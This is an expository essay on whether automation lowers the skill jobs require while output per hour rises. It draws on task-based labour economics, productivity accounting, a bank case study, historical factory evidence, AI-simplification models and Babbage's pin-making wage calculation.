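# Automation and the incentive to keep workers low-skilled while measured output rises

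## Skill, output and the claim to be tested

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people did before. It usually lets a firm produce more per hour of work. It can also change how much skill the work takes, and a reduction in skill is called deskilling. Some critics think firms want both effects. In their view, firms automate partly so that they can employ less skilled people, who cost less and are easier to replace, while rising output hides what the workers have lost. Others answer that machines mostly take over dull work and leave people with the harder and better-paid part. Judging between these views requires clarity about what a job consists of, what skill is, and what productivity figures measure.

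### Jobs and tasks

Economists who study automation usually begin with the task, a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of airline gate agents. Machines now print boarding passes and assign seats, which the agents used to do, but the agents still find new flights for passengers who need them, and computers have made them quicker at it.

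Autor defines skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A skill produces output only when someone applies it to a task. The distinction between skills and tasks matters because automation moves tasks from people to machines and from one group of people to another, so a worker can keep a skill fully intact and find that no employer has a task for it.

The bundles of tasks that make up jobs also change. Splitting work among more people lets each of them specialise but requires more coordination, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) takes from older economic theory the idea that this trade-off sets the boundaries of jobs. When a machine takes over a task, the firm may leave the rest of the bundle alone, fill the gap with other work, or give the remaining tasks to somebody else. Bundling also affects pay. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives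 the example of a professor who does research, teaches and does small chores, and whose salary reflects the skill that the whole bundle demands. The university in effect pays a professor's rate for the chores.

The skill mix of a firm or an economy is the share of its work that people at each skill level do. This mix can shift toward low-skilled work without any job changing. If a hotel company opens ten more hotels but no more head offices, cleaners will make up a larger share of its staff, even though each cleaner and accountant does the same work as before.

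### Two senses of deskilling

A café replaces its espresso machine with one that grinds, measures and times the coffee at the press of a button. A new employee who once needed weeks of practice to make a decent cup can now learn in an afternoon. This is job deskilling, a change that lets a less skilled person do a job, or one operation in it, that used to need more skill.

Skill erosion is a person's loss of ability, or failure to gain it, because a tool does the work that would have given them practice. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to cross the city without it, and a younger driver who had the device from the start may never have learned the way.

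Job deskilling lowers the skill a job requires, while skill erosion lowers the skill a worker has. When a café installs a push-button machine, its jobs immediately require less skill, but the baristas have not yet lost any. Conversely, a hospital may still require doctors qualified to read scans unaided, even as years of reading them with software make those doctors worse at it. One often leads to the other, since a barista who only presses buttons will in time lose the skill, but each has to be shown separately.

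Skill erosion also differs in whom it affects. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes doctors who lose an ability through lack of practice from doctors who never learn it because medical training has dropped it, and both from a profession in which nobody remembers how to do the task. An employer can send someone on a refresher course only while there is still someone to teach it. The same work argues that skills erode only once regular practice has become unnecessary, so the practical worry is what happens if the technology fails. That seems too narrow from the worker's side, because a worker's outside option is what he or she could earn in the next best job, and the next employer may not have the tool.

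### What a productivity figure counts

Measured output is whatever goods and services the firm or the statistician counts. The usual figure is output per hour worked, also called labour productivity. Total factor productivity divides output by all measured inputs combined, including capital as well as labour.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two firms that differ in labor productivity but not in total factor productivity. Alice's firm digs a mile of trench a day with ten people and no machine. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's output per hour worked is five times Alice's, but his total factor productivity is the same because he has replaced eight wages with a machine of equal cost.

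That example does not involve skill, but this invented one does. A workshop employs ten sign painters, each working eight hours a day. The owner then rents a machine that cuts the letters, and four operators can run it after a week's training. Materials cost the same either way, so the example omits them.

| | Painting by hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 painters | 4 operators |
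| Hours a day | 80 | 32 |
| Wage per hour | $30 | $20 |
| Wages per day | $2,400 | $640 |
| Machine per day | none | $1,700 |
| Total cost per day | $2,400 | $2,340 |
| Signs per day | 240 | 240 |
| Signs per hour worked | 3 | 7.5 |
| Cost per sign | $10.00 | $9.75 |

Output per hour has gone up two and a half times. Total cost has fallen by 2.5%, and total factor productivity, with each input valued at its price, has risen by about the same amount. The jobs need much less skill than before.

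The table also puts a dollar value on the incentive to use less skilled workers. If the owner had to pay the people on the machine the painters' wage of $30, their 32 hours would cost $960. With the machine's $1,700, the total would be $2,660, more than painting by hand. At these prices the machine saves money only because it lets the owner hire people at a lower wage. If the machine cost $900 a day, the saving in hours would justify it on its own, and the lower wage would save another $320 a day. Which case a real firm is in depends on wages and machine costs, which output per hour does not include.

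Official statisticians do make some allowance for skill. The formula they use to link the two kinds of productivity appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook. Roughly:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (labour's share of cost × growth in labour composition) + (capital's share of cost × growth in capital per hour)

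Labour composition represents the skill and experience of the people who work the hours. Suppose capital's share is 0.4 and labour's is 0.6, and in one year capital per hour grows by 7.5%, labour composition falls by 1% and total factor productivity grows by 0.6%. Output per hour then grows by 3.0 − 0.6 + 0.6, or 3%. So published output per hour can rise by 3% while the workforce becomes less skilled and efficiency hardly improves, if firms have bought enough equipment. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns for a similar reason that a temporary surge of investment can be a misleading sign of where an economy is heading.

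But this allowance is coarse. To work out labour composition for an industry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 192 groups: eight by age, six by education, two by sex, and two by whether they are employees or self-employed. It then weights each group's hours by its share of the wage bill. The method doesn't test ability. If the sign workshop's operators matched the painters in age, sex and schooling, they would be placed in the same groups. A 45-year-old graduate also stays in her group whether she has kept her skill or lost it, which is one reason to think of skill as an asset that the accounts leave out.

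### How researchers measure skill

Nobody observes skill directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and each misses something that matters here.

The occupation title is the easiest measure of skill to obtain. The International Standard Classification of Occupations, which the International Labour Organization maintains and many countries follow, sorts occupations into four broad skill levels. Hunter (2017), a statistician at the organisation, lists among its problems that the second level is too broad, in *Options and possibilities for the future revision of the International Standard Classification*. A worker can therefore move to a much less demanding job and stay at the same level. Titles also hide differences between people who share them, and as Autor points out, the task descriptions that researchers attach to titles are static, so they will probably understate how much work has changed.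 *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 editions of O\*NET, the US government's database of job descriptions, and found that tasks had changed to some extent in 46% of the occupations it could match, while their titles and codes stayed the same. Part of that may be the database catching up with older changes, since updating it is slow and expensive.

Job advertisements give a more current picture. They describe both what the candidate must be or hold, such as a degree or a licence, and what the new employee will do. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which covers 752.6 million Chinese advertisements, separates the two. An employer with too many applicants can ask for a degree that the work never uses, so the stated requirement rises while the tasks stay the same or get easier. Some researchers instead rate the work itself, either through experts or by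 asking the people who do it. According to the review article *Skill*, most of them look at how complex the work is and how much say the worker has over how to do it. These can also change separately, since a firm can take decisions away from people whose work stays complicated.

Data on years of schooling are easy to collect, but they describe the person rather than the job, and a graduate may be doing work that doesn't require a degree. As the OECD's *The Survey of Adult Skills and the measurement of human capital* explains, a qualification certifies what someone had learned at one point in time, and people both gain and lose skills afterwards. Years of schooling therefore cannot detect skill erosion, because they don't fall when skills do. The quality of education also varies among people with the same number of years. Deming and Silliman (2025), in *Skills and human capital in the labor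 market*, object to treating skill as a single quantity, since social skills and decision-making earn their own rewards.

As a measure of skill, wages have the advantage of reflecting a judgement that an employer has backed with money. But pay depends on scarcity as well as skill. If twice as many people learn to weld, welders' pay will probably fall, even though existing welders are as skilled as before. Pay can also include a rent, the part above the worker's best alternative, which may come from a union or an employer's good luck. And anyone who measures skill by wages cannot then test whether a loss of skill lowers wages, because the measure assumes the answer.

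The remaining option is to test people directly. The OECD's survey tests adults in literacy, numeracy and what it calls adaptive problem solving, and its results are up to date and comparable between countries. But it leaves out vocational, professional and firm-specific skills, so sign painters could lose their whole craft and still score as well as before. A test meant to find skill erosion has to cover the ability in question, and people have to take it without the automated tool.

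Job titles, ratings and the task lists in advertisements are evidence about job deskilling, while tests are the best evidence about skill erosion. Wages reflect both, along with many other factors, so a study that reports "falling skill" from wages alone does not establish whether jobs required less skill, workers lost skill, or something else affected pay.

### The claim

Put carefully, the suspicion that firms automate in order to keep workers low-skilled, under cover of rising output, is a chain of four links.

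1. Automation lowers the skill that a job needs.
2. The firm gains from that lower requirement itself, beyond the saving in time.
3. The output figures do not show the loss.
4. The gain goes mainly to the firm.

The first link concerns only the deskilling of jobs, and it depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If the machine does the easy part of a job, the work left for people is harder. Beyond the time saved, a firm could gain from lower wages, as in the sign workshop, from spending less on training, or from having workers who are easier to replace and so less able to bargain. It could also gain nothing more than time, and if it prefers skilled people to run the machine, it has no reason to want low-skilled workers.

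The loss that output figures leave out may be of either kind. Measures of labour composition include part of it when firms replace experienced people with school-leavers, but nearly none of it when the same people stay and slowly lose skill. Some of the loss may appear later as lower output, once the tool fails or is given a case it cannot handle, so the length of the study period matters a great deal. The owner of the sign workshop saves at most $60 a day, and competitors who rent the same machine may force her to pass that saving on to customers. The machine's owner now collects $1,700 a day that used to be painters' wages.

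Evidence for one link in the claim is not evidence for the next, and a rise in output alone supports none of them. Bob's firm, which uses an excavator, digs five times as much trench per hour as Alice's, which uses spades. But an excavator driver probably needs more skill than someone with a spade, the two firms have the same costs, and Bob has no gain to keep.

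## What skill a job needs after some of its tasks are automated

Whether automation lowers the skill a job needs depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of two groups of American clerks. Accounting clerks had recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and traced discrepancies. Stock and inventory clerks had checked goods against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Over those years, accounting clerks' average hourly pay rose after inflation from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

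Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the skill a job needs after automation depends on which tasks are left to people. Once computers did the bookkeeping, accounting clerks spent more of their time solving problems and making decisions, which takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks still had to count, stock and weigh goods, which takes less training than the calculations they no longer did.

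### The expertise model

Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to perform a particular task. They assume that a person who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones, and that a worker must personally do every task in the job that no machine does. For example, professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows why the expense arose.

A hypothetical insurance claims clerk splits an eight-hour day equally among five tasks.

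| Task | Expertise needed (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Open and sort the post | 1 |
| Enter the claim in the system | 2 |
| Check that the policy covers the damage | 4 |
| Work out the payment | 6 |
| Judge whether a doubtful claim is genuine | 9 |

Suppose people are spread evenly along the scale from 0 to 10. Then only one person in ten can do the whole job. The next table compares a machine that sorts the post with one that judges doubtful claims.

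| | All five tasks | Machine sorts the post | Machine judges doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of the clerk's tasks | 4.4 | 5.25 | 3.25 |
| Hardest task left | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| People able to do the whole job | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Hours a day on each remaining task | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

The post machine gives the clerk more time for each remaining task, so she can handle a quarter more claims per hour. Few people can replace her, so her pay should rise. The judging machine raises her output by the same amount, but four times as many people can now do her job, and their competition pulls the wage down. She can still spot a false claim as well as ever, so this is job deskilling without skill erosion. A manager who saw only output per hour could not tell the two cases apart.

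The post machine does not shrink the pool of qualified people in this example, because the hardest task still sets the entry requirement. The same is true in Autor and Thompson's formal model, where employment in such a job falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. In their data analysis, they acknowledge using the average expertise of a job's tasks instead of the expertise needed for the hardest one. In a real office the pool might well shrink, since a clerk who can handle one doubtful claim a week may not be able to handle ten.

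The formal model also has a time dimension. Each job has a number φ between 0 and 1, which is the expertise of its hardest task. Besides expert tasks, the job contains generic ones that anybody can do and no machine can, and a constant θ, larger than 1, sets how many. Machines can do every expert task up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. Capital's share of the job's income equals the share of tasks that machines do:

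α(φ) = min(φ, I) / (φ + θ(1 − φ))

Autor and Thompson set θ at 1.5 in their illustrations, so a job with φ = 0.6 has equal amounts of expert and generic work. Capital receives 25% of the job's income when I reaches 0.3 and 50% when I reaches 0.6. Until I reaches 0.6, the worker's pay keeps rising, because each automated task makes the remaining work more productive. When a machine takes over the last expert task, pay drops at once to the wage for generic work and more people enter the job.

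The same technology can help an occupation for decades and then hurt it. In the model, automation always raises total output and always leaves somebody worse off. Less expert newcomers can enter a job that had excluded them, while the people already in it lose their pay premium. But firms in the model compete away all profit, so the model has no bearing on whether an employer could keep what it saves on pay.

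### Forty years of American occupations

To test the argument, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of thousands of tasks using the vocabulary of official job descriptions. People who deal with something every day tend to coin a special word for it, so a description that uses the word "conduit" probably refers to expert work. Scores are therefore higher when the words are rare and tend to appear in only one subject. Some simple words, such as "mop", are also rare in print and would score too high, so they corrected for these with a list of words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know. Executives still score too low, because their tasks are described in vague terms such as "prepare plans". Despite these faults, the scores are correlated with pay. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 31 log points more (roughly 36%), and a good part of the link remains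 after allowing for education.

They then compared each occupation's tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 edition of its successor, the O\*NET database. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that tasks with similar meanings had similar lists. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added.

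About 13% of file clerks' tasks disappeared. These scored −1.55 against an occupational average of 0.22, and their removal raised the average by 0.23. New tasks made up 5% of the 2018 list and scored −4.79, which lowered the average by 0.28. This calculation can go wrong when it counts an old task done on a newer machine as a new task. For example, punching data onto cards disappeared and typing data into a computer was added, but a file clerk might reasonably consider them the same task.

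Across 303 occupations, with pay and employment from the 1980 census and a 2018 survey, the pattern fits the model:

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | about 1.8% higher | about 5% lower |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | about 3.3% higher | about 14% higher |

Each row holds the other constant, and the estimates allow for differences between twelve broad occupational groups. As predicted, removing expert tasks by itself goes with lower pay, and removing inexpert tasks goes with higher pay. Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay later fell in occupations where they calculated a loss of expertise and rose where they calculated a gain. This is stronger evidence of cause than comparing changes that happened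 at the same time, because the task lists predate the automation.

The relationship is reliable but explains little about any one occupation, since changes in expertise account for about 4% of the differences in wage growth. Some of the fall in pay may come from less expert people entering the job, and some from lower pay for those already there. Autor and Thompson find signs of both but cannot confidently separate them. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks could instead have fallen because each became so productive that firms needed fewer. Four occupations, including telephone operators and lathe operatives, shrank drastically, which conflicts with the model's assumption that some generic work always remains.

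The average expertise that jobs require rose slightly between 1980 and 2018, by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation generally lowers the skill of jobs. Expertise rose in ten of the twelve broad occupational groups. The exceptions were farming and mining, and cleaning and protective services. Many jobs lost expert tasks, but losses were about as common as gains.

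### One bank, two floors

Autor and Thompson take a job's bundle of tasks as given, but an employer can also rearrange it. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, that did this in two different ways with the same technology. From 1998 they interviewed managers, supervisors and hourly staff, watched people work in two departments, and collected the bank's records of output and pay. In 1994 the bank had begun to photograph cheques so that several employees could view the same one on their screens at once. It had also installed software that read the amounts.

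Before the bank introduced the software, a single proof machine operator in the department downstairs handled each batch of ordinary deposits from start to finish. She removed the staples, turned the cheques the same way, keyed in the amounts, added them up and tracked down any errors. The bank then followed a template from the equipment's vendor and split the tasks the software could not do into three jobs.

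| Job | Year | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) | Staff per million cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator | 1988 | $10.03 | 67 |
| Cheque preparer | 1998 | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | 1998 | $10 plus a bonus | 15 |
| Image balancer | 1998 | $11.00 | 22 |

The preparer's job is a clear case of deskilling, since most adults could remove staples and straighten cheques without training. Image balancers kept the hardest part of the old job, working out why a deposit did not add up, and did it on a computer after 36 hours of classes. Most of the former operators became image balancers. The best keyers, who typed in amounts the software could not read, earned $13.50 an hour with bonuses.

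Paying the 16 preparers the balancers' $11 would have cost the bank about $24 more per million cheques for each hour the staff worked. Needing 14 fewer people saved about $140 at the old wage. The lower skill requirement therefore saved the bank roughly a sixth as much as the reduction in staff. Average pay did not fall, since it would have been about $10.27 even if every keyer had earned only the basic $10.

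The upstairs department dealt with exceptions such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and large cheques whose signatures needed checking. Originally, each clerk did one narrow job, such as verifying signatures or handling stopped cheques, and staff turnover was 30% a year. A customer who stopped a cheque that also caused an overdraft could be charged two fees by mistake, because no clerk saw both problems. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks wanted to divide the work by customer account. Each clerk then received 80 hours of training to deal with every kind of exception.

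Before the change, 650 people handled 65,000 exceptions a day. Reorganising the jobs, with the clerks still working on paper, cut the staff to 530, and digital images cut it to 470 a year later. About two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from redesigning the jobs. Output per worker rose by 38%, which surprised the managers. Average pay reached $13.50 an hour in 1998. It is usually compared with $10.64 in 1993, but that figure leaves out the fifth of the staff in more responsible grades, so the comparison overstates the rise. The managers also began to recruit college graduates for the first time. Almost all of the 180 positions that disappeared had belonged to people with only a high-school education.

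The technology removed some tasks on both floors, and managers decided how to divide the rest. Autor and colleagues explain their choices by how much the remaining tasks depended on each other. Downstairs, one person could straighten cheques and another balance deposits with little loss, since cheque images had removed the need to carry paper between them. Upstairs, knowing about a stopped cheque helped the clerk deal with an overdraft, and customer service mattered more. Managers still had some discretion, as some other banks kept their narrow exceptions jobs after introducing images. Autor and colleagues suspected that the broad jobs would prevail in the long run but thought it too early to say. A study of one bank cannot show how often managers choose either way, but it does show that a firm could raise output while broadening jobs and paying more for them upstairs and narrowing jobs downstairs.

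### Machines and skill before and after 1890

Both cases come from the computer age. Many economists believe machines have favoured skilled workers since at least the early twentieth century. Goldin and Katz found in 1998 that skill requirements rose in industries where new machinery made continuous mass production possible. Nineteenth-century factories seem to have worked differently. *People and Machines*, by Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, applies the same measure to both periods, using American manufacturing between 1860 and 1930.

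Lafortune and colleagues measure skill by literacy, the only indicator widely available for the period that does not depend on the job a person held. Factories may attract workers who suit their machines, so simply comparing places could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this problem, they use immigration. New arrivals tended to settle where people from their country already lived, which changed the literacy of a county's workforce for reasons that had little to do with its factories. They then examine how much capital manufacturers used after such a change.

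The key quantity, κ, is the percentage by which capital per low-skilled worker rises when the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers rises by 1%. How to interpret κ depends partly on the share of total pay that goes to skilled workers.

| Value of κ | Effect of more capital on workers' productivity |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Lowers that of the skilled, raises that of the less skilled |
| Between 0 and the skilled share of pay | Raises both, the less skilled more |
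| Between the skilled share of pay and 1 | Raises both, the skilled more |
| Above 1 | Raises that of the skilled, lowers that of the less skilled |

Between 1860 and 1880, capital in manufacturing made both more and less skilled workers more productive, but the less skilled gained more. A manufacturer who bought machines therefore had reason to employ a larger share of less skilled workers. After about 1890, a manufacturer who bought machines had reason to employ a smaller share of them.

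The difference mattered for wages after 1897, when immigration from southern and eastern Europe raised the supply of illiterate workers, relative to literate ones, by 35%. In simulations, the relative wage of illiterate workers had to fall by at most 7% for factories with the later technology to absorb them, compared with as much as 35% under the earlier technology. Employers with the later technology could add machinery more slowly where less skilled workers were plentiful, which kept those workers' productivity up.

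Nineteenth-century evidence supports the deskilling view more than twentieth-century evidence does, although even in the nineteenth century capital raised the productivity of skilled workers. Literacy is a crude measure of skill because it separates workers into only two groups, so it would miss high-skill and low-skill jobs growing at the same time. It also describes the workers rather than the operations they performed. The 1899 government study of hand and machine labour is a better guide to those operations.

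### What happens in firms that buy machines

Counties and occupations include both firms that invest in machines and firms that don't, so the best way to learn how machines change a firm's skill mix is to compare similar firms of which only some received help buying them. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, did this in Finland, where a European Union programme gave manufacturers grants for equipment such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Using data from 1994 to 2018, they compared firms that won a grant with firms that applied and narrowly lost, and used officials' written evaluations to match similar applicants.

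Each euro of subsidy led to about 1.3 euros of investment in technology. Employment in the winning firms grew by 23% relative to the losing firms. The share of highly educated staff, average years of schooling and the share of production workers all moved in line with those at the losing firms, and so, in general, did workers' scores for cognitive performance and personality. Both groups hired more educated people over time, as did Finnish manufacturing generally, but the grants did not speed this up.

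The applications suggest a reason, since in 91% of them the firm described aims such as making new products or responding to changed demand. A maker of engine pistons bought a machine tool and a robot because its old equipment could not produce the larger, better pistons it wanted to sell. Most of these firms are small contract manufacturers that make specialised parts in small batches, and Hirvonen and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to cement, steel or high-volume assembly, where cost matters most. Data on schooling and job titles could also miss deskilling, because a machinist who now mostly loads a robot would look the same as one who cuts metal by hand. Factory visits did reveal changes in the work, such as production staff having to learn to use the new robot.

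The kind of technology may matter as much as the kind of firm. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) also studied a broader sample of Finnish manufacturers outside the grant programme, and found that investment in information technology was more strongly associated with rising worker skills than investment in machinery was. This comparison lacks the near-random element of the grants, so firms whose workers were already becoming more skilled may have bought more software.

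Since the early 2000s, a US tax rule called bonus depreciation has often let firms deduct the cost of new equipment from their taxable profits sooner, which makes machines cheaper. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, a 2021 working paper by Curtis and co-authors, used census records to compare manufacturing plants that stood to gain more from the rule with those that stood to gain less. The favoured plants acquired more capital and employed more people, especially production workers, but neither wages nor productivity grew. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper machines make firms replace production workers with a few highly trained ones. They also don't fit well with the suspicion that productivity gains hide deskilling, since productivity didn't rise.

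The pattern was less even among Canadian firms that invested in robots. Dixon, Hong and Wu, in *The Robot Revolution* (2021), found that these firms went on to employ more people in total but fewer managers. Employment of middle-skilled workers fell, while that of low-skilled and high-skilled workers rose. Such a change could leave average skill the same even as middle-skilled jobs disappeared. Their evidence also suggests that firms bought robots more to improve quality than to cut labour costs. These findings are associations, and firms that buy robots may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

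### Artificial intelligence and easier tasks

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) extend their argument to AI, saying that its effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes from workers as well as on how many. But AI can also make a task easier while leaving it with the worker. In the insurance office, software might list the warning signs in a doubtful claim, so that judging the claim needs a score of 6 instead of 9. The clerk still does all five tasks, but 40% of people can now do her job, the same share as if a machine had taken over the judging.

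Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and give it a separate place in their model. In their notation the output of a task is

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r) + ϕ × k

Here ℓ is the time a worker spends on the task, γ is human productivity in it, and f measures how well the worker's skills h match the skills r that the task requires. The last term is the machine's contribution, which is zero unless the task can be automated. Augmentation raises γ for everyone. Automation adds the last term. Simplification lowers r, which helps less-skilled workers more than highly skilled ones.

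Researchers estimated how skills affect pay from a long-running survey of Americans, and used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, mostly because of simplification. The jobs that grow most are often those whose relative pay drops most, as Autor and Thompson found for past automation. If less skilled workers find AI costlier to adopt, as current usage suggests, the ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

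These are simulations, and their wage forecast depends on competition forcing every employer to pay workers what they produce. An employer with some power over pay could keep part of the gain from a larger pool of applicants. The model includes one way for job deskilling to erode workers' skills. Workers learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so easier tasks teach them less and average skill falls. Althoff and Reichardt also assume that the firm decides how workers divide their time and that no contract can bind it to provide instructive work. Workers therefore cannot trade lower pay for more learning, and the firm assigns tasks based only on current output.

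Firms can also simplify a job by grouping the steps they give to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes chains of consecutive steps that AI carries out before a person checks the result. The worker needs only the skill to check the last step. A failure at any step means starting again, so the chain takes longer when the AI is less reliable. If each of three steps succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time, and the expected time is about 1.4 times that of a single attempt. An employer gains from a longer chain when the savings from hiring a cheaper worker outweigh the extra time spent on repeated attempts.

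Making tasks easier does not necessarily narrow the pay gap. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI tools that change which tasks workers can do with their existing skills but do not take over any tasks. In the model, total productivity depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, because these bottlenecks limit overall output. Wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into the same narrow set of tasks. A better tool can relieve a bottleneck while increasing crowding, so productivity and inequality have no fixed relationship.

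Job advertisements offer some evidence from real employers, though less than the size of the samples might lead readers to expect. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* uses more than 14 million advertisements posted by Chinese listed companies between 2018 and 2022, matched to a European catalogue of 13,939 skills. Firms with more AI patents asked for more skills, including some that the official description of the occupation did not yet list. The effect held when the researchers tested whether AI was the cause, using the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, so that otherwise similar firms received different numbers of patents.

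A longer list of skills does not necessarily mean a harder job. Within a single year, the same firms described the skills for a given occupation more consistently and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with", which the authors take as a sign that AI helped them put their existing needs into words. The advertisements also come almost entirely from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and patents record which firms develop AI, not which employees use it. Althoff and Reichardt report that their ratings of simplification and the other effects agree with changes in the skills that employers request in advertisements. This supports their ratings, but advertisements show only what employers ask for. Simplification lets firms hire beginners for work that used to need experience, but whether they do so also depends on the cost of training them.

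## Dividing the work so that cheaper workers can do it

An employer can hire cheaper workers by splitting up a job, without making any task easier or buying a machine. The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained why this saves money in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had already argued that workers who do one thing all day become more dexterous, lose less time switching between tasks and think of machines to help them. Babbage accepted this but thought it left out the most important cause. A worker who makes a whole article must be able to do its hardest operation, and earns the same hourly wage while doing the easiest. A manufacturer who divides the work can pay for only the skill each operation needs. Babbage later found that the Italian economist Melchiorre Gioja had made the same point in 1815.

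### Two wage bills for a pound of pins

Suppose that making an article takes n operations. Operation i takes hᵢ hours, and people who can do it earn wᵢ an hour. The wage bill is then:

one person does everything: highest w × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

each operation has its own worker: w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The saving from dividing the work is the sum of (highest w − wᵢ) × hᵢ over all the operations, where wᵢ is the wage for operation i and hᵢ is the time it takes. The saving is zero if every operation has the same wage and positive otherwise. An operation adds most to the saving when it takes a long time and its wage is far below the highest.

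Babbage collected the figures for English pin-making. A pound of the pins he chose contained 5,546 pins. There were 12 pence in a shilling.

| Operation | Worker | Hours per pound of pins | Pay per day (pence) | Cost per pound of pins (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 0.36 | 39 | 1.25 |
| Straightening it | Woman | 0.30 | 12 | 0.28 |
| | Girl | 0.30 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Pointing | Man | 0.30 | 63 | 1.78 |
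| Making the heads | Boy | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| | Man | 0.04 | 64.5 | 0.21 |
| Fixing the heads | Woman | 4.00 | 15 | 5.00 |
| Tinning | Man | 0.11 | 72 | 0.67 |
| | Woman | 0.11 | 36 | 0.33 |
| Putting pins in paper | Woman | 2.13 | 18 | 3.20 |
| Total | | 7.69 | | 12.87 |

The man who coated the pins with tin earned the most, and Babbage reckoned his time at 6 pence an hour. If he did all the work himself, as fast as the others did, a pound of pins would take 7.69 hours and cost 46.14 pence. Dividing the work cuts the cost by 72%, to 12.87 pence. (Babbage wrote that the undivided work would cost three and three-quarter times as much, but his own figures give about 3.6.) Two long, badly paid operations, fixing the heads (19 pence saved) and papering (9.6 pence saved), account for 86% of the saving.

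Both wage bills in this calculation pay for the same 7.69 hours, so output per hour does not change. There is still a real gain, because the tinner is now free to do work that needs him. This gain would appear in the statisticians' formula for growth in output per hour as a fall in labour composition fully offset by a rise in total factor productivity.

Babbage took wages as a measure of the skill each operation needed. That is doubtful for the women who fixed the heads on pins. A skilful one could fix 20,000 a day with great effort, and her low pay may have reflected the few jobs open to women as much as the ease of the work. The manufacturer saves money either way, so Babbage's formula measures the gain from cheaper labour, which is a gain from lower skill only where less skilled workers are paid less.

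The same arithmetic applies to office work. During the French Revolution the government ordered an enormous set of mathematical tables from the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who feared he would not live long enough to finish them. In a bookshop he opened Smith's chapter on pin-making and decided to make logarithms the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people who were good at mathematics turned them into starting numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Prony had no machine, but Babbage expected his own calculating engine to one day replace the people who did the adding. In this case the division of labour came before automation and prepared the way for it.

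Babbage also predicted that dividing the work would increase the supply of workers and soon lower wages. An apprentice who learns one operation becomes useful sooner than one who spends five or seven years learning them all, so more parents will put their children into the trade. Watchmaking had 102 branches, and an apprentice learned only his master's branch and could not work in any other without more teaching. This limited his outside options much as skill erosion does, though it does not meet the earlier definition because no tool had taken over his practice.

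### Women and children in the early mills

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who wrote in praise of the factory system in 1835, thought that grading workers by skill was already out of date. He argued that the newest machines did the skilled part of the work, and that anyone of ordinary care could learn to mind them. In his view, the aim of improving machinery was to cut the cost of labour by "substituting the industry of women and children for that of men", or ordinary labourers for trained craftsmen. A mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by installing self-acting mules, which spun cotton without a skilled spinner, and dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25 shillings each. His forecast included only the men's wages, not the cost of the new machines. Ure also complained that skilled men became "self-willed", which hints at the motive of control that critics later found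 in Frederick Taylor's management methods.

The mills employed many women and children. The economic historian Joyce Burnette uses returns from about 270 British factories in 1833, in which 57% of the workers were female. The share was 58% in cotton and 78% in silk, and two-thirds of the female workers were under 21. Boys and girls earned about the same, from roughly 1 shilling and 6 pence a week at age seven to 5 shillings at fifteen. After that men earned more, and by age 30 a woman in a factory earned a third as much as a man. An employer who could put women on a man's job could therefore save a great deal.

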